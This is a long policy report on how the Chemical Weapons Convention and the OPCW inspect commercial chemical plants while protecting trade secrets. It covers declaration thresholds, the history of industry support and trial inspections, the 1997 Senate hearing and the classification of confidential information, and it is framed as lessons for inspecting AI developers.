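# Trade secrets and treaty inspections: the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex and its lessons for inspecting AI developers

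## What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of chemical companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention) is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It took effect on 29 April 1997 and is implemented by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Convention requires governments to destroy the chemical weapons they hold, and it allows international inspectors into ordinary commercial chemical plants, such as those that make ingredients for medicines, pesticides and dyes. Because these plants have trade secrets, the Convention includes a Confidentiality Annex, which has 23 paragraphs on protecting what inspectors learn. Some writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed these arrangements as a model for inspecting companies that build advanced AI systems.

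### Why a weapons ban reaches commercial plants

The Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by its owner's intended use. Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* classes toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, but the types and quantities of chemicals must fit the purpose. The same drum of liquid can therefore be a lawful raw material on one site and part of a weapon on another. A chemical test of the drum would not distinguish the two, though checking quantities, customers and records might.

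Equipment raises the same difficulty. A plant that makes organic chemicals can often switch products, so a factory with nothing suspicious today may still be able to make something suspicious next month. In its guide *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority (UKNA), the British government's office for the Convention, says such plants fall under the treaty because of this versatility.

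A ban that covered only military depots would miss all of this. Article VI therefore gives every member country the right to make and trade toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and in return requires it to open the relevant plants on its territory to verification.

### From the company to The Hague

The Convention binds countries, which it calls States Parties. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside it in September 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. The States Parties meet every year as a Conference, and an Executive Council of 41 members supervises the work between meetings. The Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff, handles daily business. It includes the inspectors and answers to a Director-General. These officials may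 not take instructions from any government, but they are citizens of States Parties, so a plant may well receive an inspector from a country whose companies compete with it.

Companies report to the OPCW only through their country's National Authority, the government office that each State Party must have to deal with the organisation. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply information and admit inspectors. The UK National Authority (UKNA) collects that information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), and files the national declarations with the OPCW over a secure link. When the OPCW notifies the UKNA of an inspection, the UKNA telephones the company and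 sends a team, usually two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, to escort the inspectors.

### Which chemicals count, and how much of them

The Convention ranks chemicals in three lists, called schedules, by their military relevance and commercial use. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could be used in weapons production but also have some legitimate uses, though industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that could also be used in weapons production but that industry makes in bulk for significant legitimate uses.

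Few companies handle Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2025, Britain issued individual licences to 11 organisations to produce, possess or use them for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes. The Convention limits the country's total holdings to one tonne. Inspectors can visit any declared production facility, whatever its output.

A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that synthesise large amounts of discrete organic chemicals. Instead of listing these chemicals, the Convention defines them as all compounds of carbon except its oxides and sulphides and the metal carbonates. The declaration limit is lower where the product contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements that also occur in several known warfare agents.

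Below Schedule 1, the amount a plant handles in a year decides whether its site must file a declaration and whether inspectors may come.

| Category | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, chemicals marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, all others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
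| Other organic chemicals, in total | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| A single organic chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 limits are in the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US government reproduces as the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on its Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. They apply to the amount a plant produced, processed or consumed in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the next year. For Schedule 3 and the fourth category, only production counts, so a company that buys such chemicals and uses them up has no plant site to declare. India's National Authority (NACWC), in *Thresholds*, tells companies that the inspection limits are generally ten times the declaration limits. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 but lower for everything below it in the table.

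Some industries have no obligations to the OPCW. Joe Biden, then a senator, listed them at a 1997 hearing on American ratification, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published as *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). They are explosives makers, hydrocarbon producers, oil refineries, polymer makers, and plants that make organic chemicals by biological processes. The last group includes breweries.

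A company above the Schedule 2 limit must file a fairly detailed annual declaration. It gives the site's owner and address, the plant's main activities, its production capacity for each declared chemical, and whether the plant is dedicated to that chemical or multi-purpose. The company also reports how much of each chemical it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported over the past year, and whether the chemical was used on site (and for what type of product), sold domestically to other industry or a trader, or exported (and to which countries). A separate declaration, due 60 days before the new year, forecasts the coming year's amounts and the periods in which the plant will make or use them. Most companies have to report much less. Biden told the hearing that about 2,000 American companies would have obligations under the treaty, and that the only reporting duty for 90 per cent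 of them would be a single brief form.

Companies do not have to declare how a plant makes its chemical, and the UKNA tells them that inspectors arrive with little if any knowledge of the manufacturing process. But the declared capacity figures and next year's production periods would be useful to a competitor's sales department. The Verification Annex takes some account of this. Any State Party may request the list of declared Schedule 2 sites, which gives their owners, addresses, main activities and chemicals but omits capacities, quantities and the destinations of sales.

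### Routine and challenge inspections

A routine inspection checks a company's declaration and does not imply suspicion. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors check that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical is present, that the declared quantities are right, and that nobody has diverted the chemicals to a prohibited use. The Technical Secretariat chooses sites by risk, based on factors such as the toxicity of the chemicals, the amounts stored and how easily the plant could be converted to make toxic chemicals. It must select them so that the company cannot predict the inspection date.

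Schedule 2 sites get at least 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to 96 hours, no more than twice in a calendar year. After the first visit, the OPCW and the State Party normally conclude a facility agreement, which sets the rules for inspecting that site. Schedule 3 and fourth-category sites get at least 120 hours' notice and a visit of up to 24 hours.

Any State Party that suspects another of breaking the Convention may demand a challenge inspection at any location in the other's territory, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse, and it may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the inspectors arrive in the country. Only the Executive Council can stop the inspection, within 12 hours and by a three-quarter majority of all its members, if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. The accusing government may also send an observer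 if the inspected government agrees. This is the more alarming of the two procedures for a company with secrets, because it can reach a site that handles no scheduled chemicals and may bring a foreign government's representative to the gate. Article IX partly addresses that worry by allowing the inspected state to protect confidential information unrelated to the Convention, though the state must still make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance.

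No State Party has ever requested a challenge inspection, though the OPCW and some governments rehearse them. Industry's experience with confidentiality since 1997 therefore comes from routine inspections, of which there had been almost 4,900 by August 2025.

### How many sites, and how many visits

By the end of May 2025, 83 States Parties had declared their relevant activities for 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The number of declared sites varies enormously between countries, but the fourth category, production of organic chemicals, tends to be the largest. India had 680 declared sites in 2023, 602 of them in the fourth category, according to its National Authority, the NACWC. In Britain, 66 organisations declared production of organic chemicals in 2025, down from 153 in 1998, while nine made declarations for Schedule 2, one for Schedule 1 and none for Schedule 3. Some declared sites are not open to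 inspection because they fall below the higher limits in the table.

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 States Parties in 2025. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) breaks them down:

| Type of site | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 130 |

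The budget that the OPCW (2025) adopted in November 2025 provides for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India (2025) told the other States Parties that 241 a year had been the established practice before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the OPCW (2015) gave the same figure. The OPCW may not return to that level. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing even the 210 inspections planned for that year.

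Inspections are rare for most companies. British producers of organic chemicals received 13 inspections between 2023 and 2025, or roughly one a year for every sixteen organisations that filed a declaration. Schedule 2 sites are inspected more often, on average every three to four years in Britain.

### What a company stands to lose

Even if inspections are rare, a single visit can reveal confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and commercial data whose disclosure would harm the company that owns them. Examples are recipes, costs, customer lists, and process conditions such as temperature and pressure. Inspectors can learn some of this just by doing their job properly. To check that no chemical is missing, an inspector may compare the raw material that went into a plant with the product that came out. That comparison also shows how efficient the process is, which is useful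 to a competitor. The Verification Annex lists the parts of a Schedule 2 plant that are open to inspection. They include the feed lines with their valves and flow meters, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste-handling areas, and a chemical engineer can learn a good deal from examining them.

How much this matters depends on where the company's advantage lies. A commodity producer sells a standard chemical in bulk and competes on scale and on what it pays for energy and raw materials. Its rivals can often license the technology from an engineering firm, so they would learn little from seeing the reactor that they could not buy. The producer would still want to keep its costs and operating rates secret. A specialty producer makes smaller amounts of more complicated products, often for a handful of customers. Its only advantage may be its know-how, such as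 the order of the steps, the choice of catalyst, or the way to remove a stubborn impurity. Such a company may prefer not to patent its process, because a patent would make it public. If a competitor learns the secret, damages can compensate the company for the loss but cannot make the process secret again.

At the 1997 hearing the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, a fierce opponent of the treaty, argued that small and medium-sized firms had the most to fear. Biden replied that routine inspections would mostly go to the large manufacturers that supported it. Size is a rough guide to the risk at best, and the treaty's schedules offer a better one. They suggest that inspectors have the most reason to look closely at some of the plants where a close look could do the most harm. Schedule 3 chemicals typically come from commodity producers, where an inspection lasts a day. Schedule 2 chemicals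 are made in smaller volumes and are more likely to come from specialty producers, where inspectors may stay for four days, with access to records and the right to take samples. In the fourth category, which accounted for nearly two thirds of the visits in 2025, the OPCW is interested in versatile equipment, which specialty producers tend to own.

Article VIII requires the OPCW to verify "in the least intrusive manner possible" and to request only the information it needs. An inspector has to learn enough to tell whether the declaration is true, but no more, because he could otherwise leave with the details of the company's process.

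## Why the chemical industry accepted inspections

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas during the First World War. It then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war but allowed countries to keep making them. In 1997 the industry's leading trade association asked the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, a much stricter treaty that would bring foreign inspectors into its members' plants. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces the change of attitude to the Vietnam War. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their image, and the larger companies began to avoid any connection with chemical warfare.

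### The industry joins the talks in Geneva

Diplomats negotiated the Convention in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum in which some 40 countries took part directly. According to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), the work was unsystematic until 1980, when the forum set up a special body for it. In 1984 the delegations agreed on the structure of a joint draft, known as the rolling text, which they revised until they finished it in 1992. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had only simple arrangements for carrying it out. The United States and Britain in particular would not accept the same for chemical weapons, partly because armies had used chemical weapons repeatedly and considered them more valuable in battle than biological ones.

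The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose 180 or so member companies owned more than 90 per cent of American production capacity, began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. The companies no longer made the weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They preferred helping to shape the treaty to receiving a finished text they disliked. Supporting a ban was also good publicity, and opposing one would have looked terrible. In October 1987 the CMA's board formally committed the association to work for the treaty. A group of senior executives from ten major companies, chaired by Will Carpenter of Monsanto, met American officials regularly to discuss unresolved points.

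In the 1980s, industry associations in other Western countries also came to support a treaty in principle, but they insisted on adequate protection for confidential business information. On that basis, they began to meet the negotiators regularly in Geneva. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) links their cooperation to the new momentum in the talks, which followed Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran and an improvement in relations between Washington and Moscow.

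### The Canberra conference

In the late 1980s the talks were stuck on technical problems, such as how to separate chemicals that matter for weapons from those in ordinary industrial use. *The Australia Group at 40*, published in Pearls and Irritations, recounts that Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, chaired a Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons to break the impasse. It met in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989 with about 400 delegates. Australia's prime minister at the time counted 65 governments (Hawke 1989), though other reports give slightly different figures. The industry delegates represented about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity.

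The conference produced a seven-point joint industry statement that expressed "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and called on governments to settle their differences over the treaty. Tom Reynolds, Australia's chief industry delegate, told reporters that the global industry had never before made a statement on anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* treated the agreement as a milestone because the major producers had until then been divided over inspections. American, European, Japanese and Australian associations had spent months preparing the agreement. The last obstacle was the reluctance of delegates from developing countries, who feared that a ban would hold back their economies.

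The statement did not bind any company to admit an inspector, and some of its supporters gave reason for doubt. According to the Los Angeles Times, they included Iran and Iraq, which had accused each other of chemical attacks, and European industries with links to Libya's weapons programme. Libya and Syria stayed away from the conference. The conference probably mattered more because it led to an international forum of industry associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain. The forum met regularly in Geneva and advised the negotiators on how chemical plants work.

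The draft treaty concentrated routine inspections on plants that handled particular listed chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the forum's industry associations asked the negotiators to open to inspection every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their precursors, and to choose among them at random. This would share the burden more evenly between countries, and each plant would have only a small chance of a visit. In return, the associations wanted procedures that protected their legitimate business interests.

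The negotiators widened the inspections considerably, though less than the industry had asked. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the US government at first favoured the proposal but then worried about exposing sensitive military sites that made or stored the chemicals. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition to protect their young chemical industries. The fourth category of plants owes something to the industry's lobbying, but Germany, Britain and Sweden had also put forward their own schemes for wider inspections.

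### Trial inspections

While diplomats negotiated the draft convention, governments tested its proposed rules through national trial inspections, in which a country inspected a site on its own territory and usually reported the results to Geneva. Australia submitted a paper on a trial at a chemical plant as early as June 1986, according to the document catalogue of CBW Events. By March 1989 the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had all recently held mock inspections of chemical plants, according to the French chairman of the talks, cited in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis 1989). The Conference on Disarmament later received reports from Egypt and France. By 1993 countries had held more than 200 trial inspections, at government as well as industrial sites.

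The first three American trials took place at working chemical plants.

| Date | Plant | Product | Procedure tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1989 | Akzo Chemicals, Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia | DMMP, a chemical convertible into nerve agents | Routine inspection |
| March 1990 | Alcolac, Baltimore, Maryland | Thiodiglycol, one step from mustard agent | Routine inspection |
| September 1990 | Monsanto, Luling, Louisiana | A herbicide containing phosphorus | Challenge inspection |

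The participants at Baltimore went through every step that a Schedule 2 site would later face: a declaration, a first inspection, a draft facility agreement and a routine inspection. The company installed a locked container on site for the documents and drawings that inspectors would need on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.

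At Luling, the organisers asked a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant to join the inspection team as a spy and collect as much proprietary information as he could. By looking at the equipment and reading plant records, he learned enough about the process to save a competitor significant development time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment calls this perhaps a worst case, because he had two and a half days to concentrate on spying, did no ordinary inspection work, and had less supervision than his colleagues. But he was the company's own engineer, working in good faith under the draft rules, and the result shows that industry's fear of inspections was reasonable.

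The trials' effect on the treaty text is less clear. Neither Greco nor the Office of Technology Assessment traces a particular clause to a trial at a chemical plant. Both say the trials helped develop the inspection procedures, and Greco adds that several trial reports stressed the need for a cooperative atmosphere between inspectors and plant staff. By 1991 an appendix to the rolling text contained a draft system for classifying information. One category was for information that must never leave the inspected site. This resembles the locked container at Baltimore, but that could be a coincidence.

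The best-documented influence came from four trials that Britain held at military facilities to test a form of managed access, in which the host negotiates limits on what inspectors see. Britain concluded that inspectors could do their job without learning secrets, even where nuclear weapons were stored. The Monsanto trial used a similar approach at a commercial plant in September 1990, and by 1991 the negotiators had written managed access into the draft rules for challenge inspections. The trials also had a less formal benefit, because company managers who had seen an inspection at first hand could ask for specific safeguards instead of objecting to inspections in general.

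### The costs and risks that Congress expected

The trials gave Congress its first evidence on costs. The company in the first American trial, apparently Akzo, spent $10,000 and about 100 hours of staff time preparing for it. Industry representatives warned that a real visit by foreign inspectors would go differently. The Defense Department estimated costs of $200,000 to $500,000 for the largest and most sensitive sites, such as those making composite materials for stealth aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the higher figures might be exaggerated because some expenses, such as equipment covers, would arise only once, the department had probably assumed too many staff, and companies would get better at hosting inspectors.

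Paperwork was a smaller worry for large companies, because they already did so much of it. Environmental regulation cost the American chemical industry about $4.9 billion in 1992, and about 1,700 of one manufacturer's roughly 50,000 employees spent most of their time on data for regulators. The new declarations would burden small firms more. A custom manufacturer, which makes batches to order, often cannot predict its production for the coming year and would have to amend its forecasts repeatedly.

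The Office of Technology Assessment took industrial espionage seriously but expected the Convention to add little to it. Eight of the eleven chemical companies that answered a 1992 survey had suffered attempts to steal proprietary information. The survey was weak evidence, since only 246 of 5,000 companies across all industries replied, and victims were probably more likely to do so. Still, it suggested that competitors already had other ways to get at secrets. To steal a particular process through an inspection, a foreign firm would need an agent on the inspectorate who was assigned to the right team and knew what to look for. Bribing a current or former employee would usually be easier. The Office concluded that companies could manage the risk if they prepared well, for instance by covering sensitive equipment and training the staff who would escort inspectors.

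### The Senate hearing of April 1997

These questions came up again in the last weeks before the Convention took effect, when the United States had not yet ratified it. On 15 April 1997 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard from business witnesses on both sides.

William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would manage the inspections, argued that most American companies would hardly notice the treaty. He expected about 2,000 plant sites to file declarations, more than 90 per cent of them on a three-page form. About 140 firms would have to give more detail, and inspectors would make routine visits to some 40 commercial sites a year. Before the inspectors came, his staff would ask each company what it did not want them to see and draft a facility agreement accordingly.

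Frederick Webber, the CMA's president, said that the industry's top priority in the negotiations had been to protect confidential business information, and that it had succeeded. Only about 200 facilities would face both declarations and inspections, and most of them belonged to CMA members. The day before, the CMA's board had signed a letter urging the Senate to approve the treaty.

Helms, the committee's chairman, disputed Webber's right to speak for business. He said the CMA had 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 companies and perhaps as many as 8,000. Webber answered that a third of his members had annual sales below $100 million and that he counted them as small businesses. The CMA represented nearly all of the industry's production capacity but only a small share of its companies, and the companies outside it had taken little part in the negotiations.

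Ralph Johnson, a vice president of Dixie Chemical, testified against the treaty's inspections but did not ask the Senate to reject the treaty. Dixie was a Texas company with about 200 employees that made specialty organic chemicals and handled none of the chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules. Johnson supported the treaty's aim, left its foreign policy to the senators, and said that the declaration would not be unduly burdensome. From a rough comparison with Environmental Protection Agency visits, he estimated that an inspection might cost up to $50,000. His main concern was the "highly probable loss of confidential business information". An inspector who watched one of Dixie's reactors would learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst and ingredients.

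Joe Biden, the senior Democrat on the committee, told Johnson that his chance of being inspected was not much better than his chance of winning the lottery. The treaty capped inspections of Schedule 3 and fourth-category plants at 20 a year for any one country. Johnson replied that the parties could revisit the cap after a few years. Biden first thought that any increase would need the Senate's approval, then conceded that Johnson might be right, because the cap was in an annex. The following month, Biden confirmed in a letter to Johnson that the other parties could in theory raise the cap, though the US government would oppose this.

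Sterling Chemicals estimated in a letter that preparing for and managing one inspection would cost $200,000 to $300,000 or more, before any duplicate sampling and analysis. It said it could not accept a foreign team with "almost unlimited access to process knowledge and data". Webber pointed out that a Sterling executive, J. Virgil Waggoner, had just signed the CMA's letter in favour of the treaty. His signature weakens Sterling's letter as evidence of opposition, but it does not answer the company's concerns. The two letters also suggest that some CMA members had real doubts despite their public unity.

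Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official then at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, focused on challenge inspections. These could reach a biotechnology company that had never heard of the treaty, and a facility agreement for routine visits would not protect the company. Reinsch relied on managed access, but Bailey replied that even samples taken outside a building had revealed secrets in mock inspections.

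Bailey and Biden also argued about the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people and companies against unreasonable searches. Biden said that a company could turn inspectors away until a judge issued a search warrant. Bailey agreed, but asked why other countries would not then find their own constitutional reasons to refuse inspections. This was probably the opponents' best argument about the treaty's design, because any legal right that protected an innocent American company might also help a guilty government elsewhere. Biden answered that challenge inspections were never meant to be frivolous, so it was fair to require a good reason for one.

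The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds majority. The industry's support removed an obvious objection, but it may not have decided the outcome. Chuck Hagel, a Republican who chaired part of the hearing, said he would vote on national security grounds and that commercial questions mattered much less to him.

### Which forecasts held up

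Supporters of the treaty were right about how often inspectors would come. The Office of Technology Assessment had estimated that the OPCW could visit up to a few thousand sites a year, some of them in private industry. Even before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out only about 241 industry inspections a year. Biden had also relayed the government's view that the OPCW would spread its visits across many countries instead of sending 20 to one. The 2025 inspections took place in 39 countries, an average of about five each, although countries with large chemical industries presumably received more. Reinsch had forecast very few challenge inspections, and no country has requested one, so Bailey's worst case remains untested.

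Johnson was right to expect attention to plants like his. Webber had correctly assured the committee that makers of unscheduled organic chemicals would see no inspectors for the first three years, but these plants now receive most of the OPCW's industry inspections.

The cost forecasts varied so much because the witnesses had different plants and different precautions in mind. British producers of organic chemicals have recently been inspected about once every sixteen years on average. At that rate, even the upper end of Sterling's range would come to less than $20,000 a year. This doesn't make Sterling's figure wrong, since a company might still have to spend most of the money before the first visit, and a small firm would find it harder to absorb. But it suggests that inspections were unlikely to become the permanent drain on American competitiveness that some opponents predicted.

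The industry's associations still support the Convention. In *Statement René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink*, van Sloten (2018) told the OPCW's member states that the global industry association's support was unwavering. A lobby group that has praised a treaty for decades is unlikely to denounce it at an official conference, but it would have had good reason to complain if its members had found the inspections intolerable.

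### What best explains the industry's consent

Concern for reputation is the explanation that best fits the early history. The CMA endorsed a ban in 1978, six years before there was an agreed outline of the treaty, so it cannot have been responding to favourable terms. The Office of Technology Assessment took its account of the CMA's motives partly from Kyle Olson, who had been the association's spokesman. An admission that public relations played a part deserves some weight, because an insider would normally prefer to talk about principle. Pressure on the industry had grown by 1989, when the press was linking private companies to the spread of chemical weapons. But concern for its image explains only why the industry supported a ban, not why it accepted inspections, since a company can oppose chemical weapons and still fight to keep inspectors out of its plants.

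Trade penalties came later and probably had more to do with the timing of American ratification. Three years after the Convention took effect, its members would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. Webber told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that $500 million to $600 million of American trade was at risk. Helms pressed him on the number, because the CMA had earlier described $600 million as lost exports and then put the upper limit at $227 million. Webber conceded that the figure covered imports as well as exports. Even if it had all been exports, it would have been about 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in annual sales abroad.

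Webber was more worried about wider barriers. Germany had announced that it would place new restrictions on trade with non-members from 29 April, and he said of the possible damage to exports, "That, in part, is what drives us". The industry also hoped the treaty would eventually lead to looser export controls. These motives help to explain why the CMA lobbied so hard in 1997, but they can't explain why it had supported a ban for almost twenty years, most of them before there was a finished treaty that a country could stay out of.

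The thresholds and exemptions kept the number of potential opponents down. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that at least 10,000 American plants produced enough organic chemicals to fall under the treaty. Four years later, Reinsch expected it to cover about 2,000 sites of all kinds. Some of the difference may reflect the exemptions, since in 1993 it was still unclear whether polymers would count. But the treaty still covered most of the companies that campaigned for it, and they had even asked for more plants to be open to inspection.

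Many smaller firms never really consented, because they did not know about the treaty. When the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on their obligations in early 1993, only 110 took part. Some of the opposition also came from people whose plants would not face routine inspections. Wayne Spears, a manufacturer of plastic pipe fittings, told senators that he did not want inspectors in his plant. After he left, Biden said that Spears's company would not be subject to any inspection, which was a slight overstatement because a challenge inspection can go anywhere.

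Webber's preferred explanation was the confidentiality rules, which probably did the most to make inspections acceptable, but the industry first got involved for other reasons. In January 1989, after the CMA had supported a ban for a decade, Carpenter said that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential", and that a large number of the association's members had accepted this. When Helms read the remark out at the hearing, Webber replied that Carpenter had made it midway through the negotiations and now felt comfortable with the treaty's protections. If so, the rules moved the industry from reluctantly accepting a serious loss to actively supporting the treaty.

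Governments and the chemical industry both shaped these rules. Greco credits France with proposing a separate confidentiality annex in 1989, although the Office of Technology Assessment says the annex also responded to industry suggestions. The industry's influence is clearer in the facility agreements, which set rules for individual sites. Companies strongly supported these agreements. When Sweden proposed dropping them in 1991 because they cost too much, the negotiators kept them for Schedule 2 plants and made them optional for most others.

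Governments also had secrets to protect. American negotiators often talked about the needs of industry, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the harder problem was keeping foreign inspectors from learning military secrets during challenge inspections. The most important tests of managed access, which Reinsch relied on to reassure chemical companies, took place at British military bases. Chemical companies thus got some of their strongest protection because the governments negotiating the treaty wanted it too.

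## Which information is confidential and how it is classified

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), whose rules Webber credited with winning over the chemical industry, makes information confidential in either of two cases, rather than listing trade secrets. The first is that the State Party that supplied the information, and to which it refers, has designated it as confidential. The second is that the Director-General judges that unauthorised disclosure could "reasonably be expected to cause damage" to that State Party or to the mechanisms for implementing the Convention. A government does not have to give a reason for its decision, but the Director-General needs one, and the Annex mentions only harm to a country or to the treaty, not harm to a company.

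The OPCW Policy on Confidentiality (the Policy), a much longer document, does mention companies. The States Parties adopted it in May 1997 and amended it in 2005 and 2017. In the current text, the OPCW (2017) requires the Director-General to weigh four factors. Two favour secrecy: the damage that disclosure could do to a State Party, a commercial firm or other body, a citizen, the Convention or the OPCW, and the advantage it could give a particular person, country or company. The other two usually favour openness: the need to verify compliance effectively, and the benefit of spreading general information about the Convention's implementation so that people accept and trust it. Governments may consider the same factors for their own information, but they don't have to.

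The advantage factor is useful for trade secrets because a company may struggle to prove a loss even when a rival has clearly gained.

The Policy defines information broadly, to include documents, photographs and computer files, what an inspector sees or hears, and chemicals in samples, dust or filters. Even an inspector's clothes could become a source of information. Incorrect information, such as a mistaken production figure, gets the same protection as accurate information.

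### The three classes

Confidential information goes into one of three classes, depending on the two factors that favour secrecy: how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give others.

| Class | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial | General reports on verification results, routine confidential correspondence, less sensitive internal working papers |
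| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage | Unpublished information about production processes, general information about sales and costs, facility agreements, inspection plans and reports |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage, for instance to national security or commercial secrecy | Process flow diagrams, exact process conditions, site plans and photographs, samples and their analysis, detailed customer lists with the quantities sold |

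In every class, the harm may fall on the Convention, a State Party, a company, a government body or an individual. The Policy does not define "substantial" or "serious" damage or set a monetary threshold for either, and the two words mean much the same thing in ordinary English, so officials probably rely more on the examples than on the tests. In the examples, a general account of how a plant works is generally Protected, while the drawings and numbers a rival would need to copy it are generally Highly Protected.

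Annual declarations appear among the examples for all three classes because each government decides how sensitive its own declaration is. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), its guide for National Authorities, the forms have a column where officials can mark each field R, P or H for the three classes, or U for unclassified, so a site's address can have a different label from its production capacity.

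A document as a whole must carry the highest classification of anything in it. One sensitive paragraph can therefore make a long report awkward to use, so the author may label paragraphs separately. Amendments that the OPCW (2005) adopted also allow the author to collect the confidential material in an annex.

The OPCW may not publish anything a government has supplied, even if it is unclassified, unless that government agrees. The word "unclassified" could easily suggest otherwise, and the Technical Secretariat has since replaced it with the label "OPCW Official". Deputy Director-General Melono (2024) announced the change in her *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, the body that hears disputes over leaks. The procedures for the three confidential classes did not change.

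### Who chooses the label

A State Party classifies the information it supplies. When the Technical Secretariat produces a confidential document, the author proposes a class and the Director-General makes the final decision. If the document uses information from a government, it must normally be classified at least as high as its most sensitive source.

A combination of documents sometimes needs a higher classification than any of them needs separately. For example, one document might give a plant's capacity and another its actual output. Neither figure is necessarily very sensitive by itself, but together they show how much spare capacity the company has and how badly it may want new orders.

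If a government provides a document that appears confidential but has no label, the Director-General must give it a provisional classification and promptly ask the government to confirm, change or remove it. The rule is stricter during an inspection, when an inspector who learns something sensitive that nobody has labelled must treat it as Highly Protected until the inspected government specifies otherwise.

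According to the handbook's guidance to National Authorities, however, the OPCW will assume that information on a declaration form is unclassified if the classification field is blank, unless the covering letter or the form's header or footer indicates otherwise. The handbook is not binding, and under the Policy the Technical Secretariat should still give a provisional label to an obviously sensitive figure, but somebody has to notice the figure first. Before 2005, one designated office was responsible for checking incoming material for confidential content. Since then, the unit that receives a document has checked it, with help from the Office of Confidentiality and Security when the unit thinks this necessary. A company with a sensitive production forecast would be wise to ask its National Authority how it filled in the classification field.

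### How long the label lasts

A confidentiality label lasts indefinitely unless the government supplying the information sets an expiry date. This suits a recipe that may stay valuable for decades, but makes less sense for next year's production schedule, which will interest few competitors once the year is over. The Annex calls for clear criteria for the "justified durability" of confidentiality, but the Policy mostly leaves the matter to each government, which may review its old labels but has no firm duty to.

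Information can stay classified after the weapons it concerns have been destroyed. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) lists the eight countries that had declared chemical weapons but names only seven. It calls the eighth "a State Party" because that country asked for its name to be classified as highly protected information. The United States destroyed the last of the eight countries' declared stockpiles in July 2023, so the OPCW was still withholding the name more than two years after the unnamed country's weapons had been destroyed.

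Only the government that supplied an item can authorise a change to its classification, and it must do so in writing. This also applies when OPCW staff have copied the item into their own document. Other governments that have received the information, and senior OPCW staff who use it, may request a change if they have a clear operational need. If the supplying government wants a change, the Technical Secretariat must make it, although the Director-General may discuss the consequences first. If OPCW staff classified one of their own documents partly because it referred to a country, that country's government must consent before the document is declassified.

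The OPCW needs a government's written consent to lower the classification of information the government supplied, because the government has the right to choose that classification. If the OPCW could lower it without consent, that right would mean little, and governments would have a reason to disclose less. An OPCW official may also misjudge which details would help a competitor. The drawback is that a government can keep an unnecessary classification in place by not answering the request to lower it.

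Removing a label does not make the information public either. Publication requires a separate approval.

### What the label does not control

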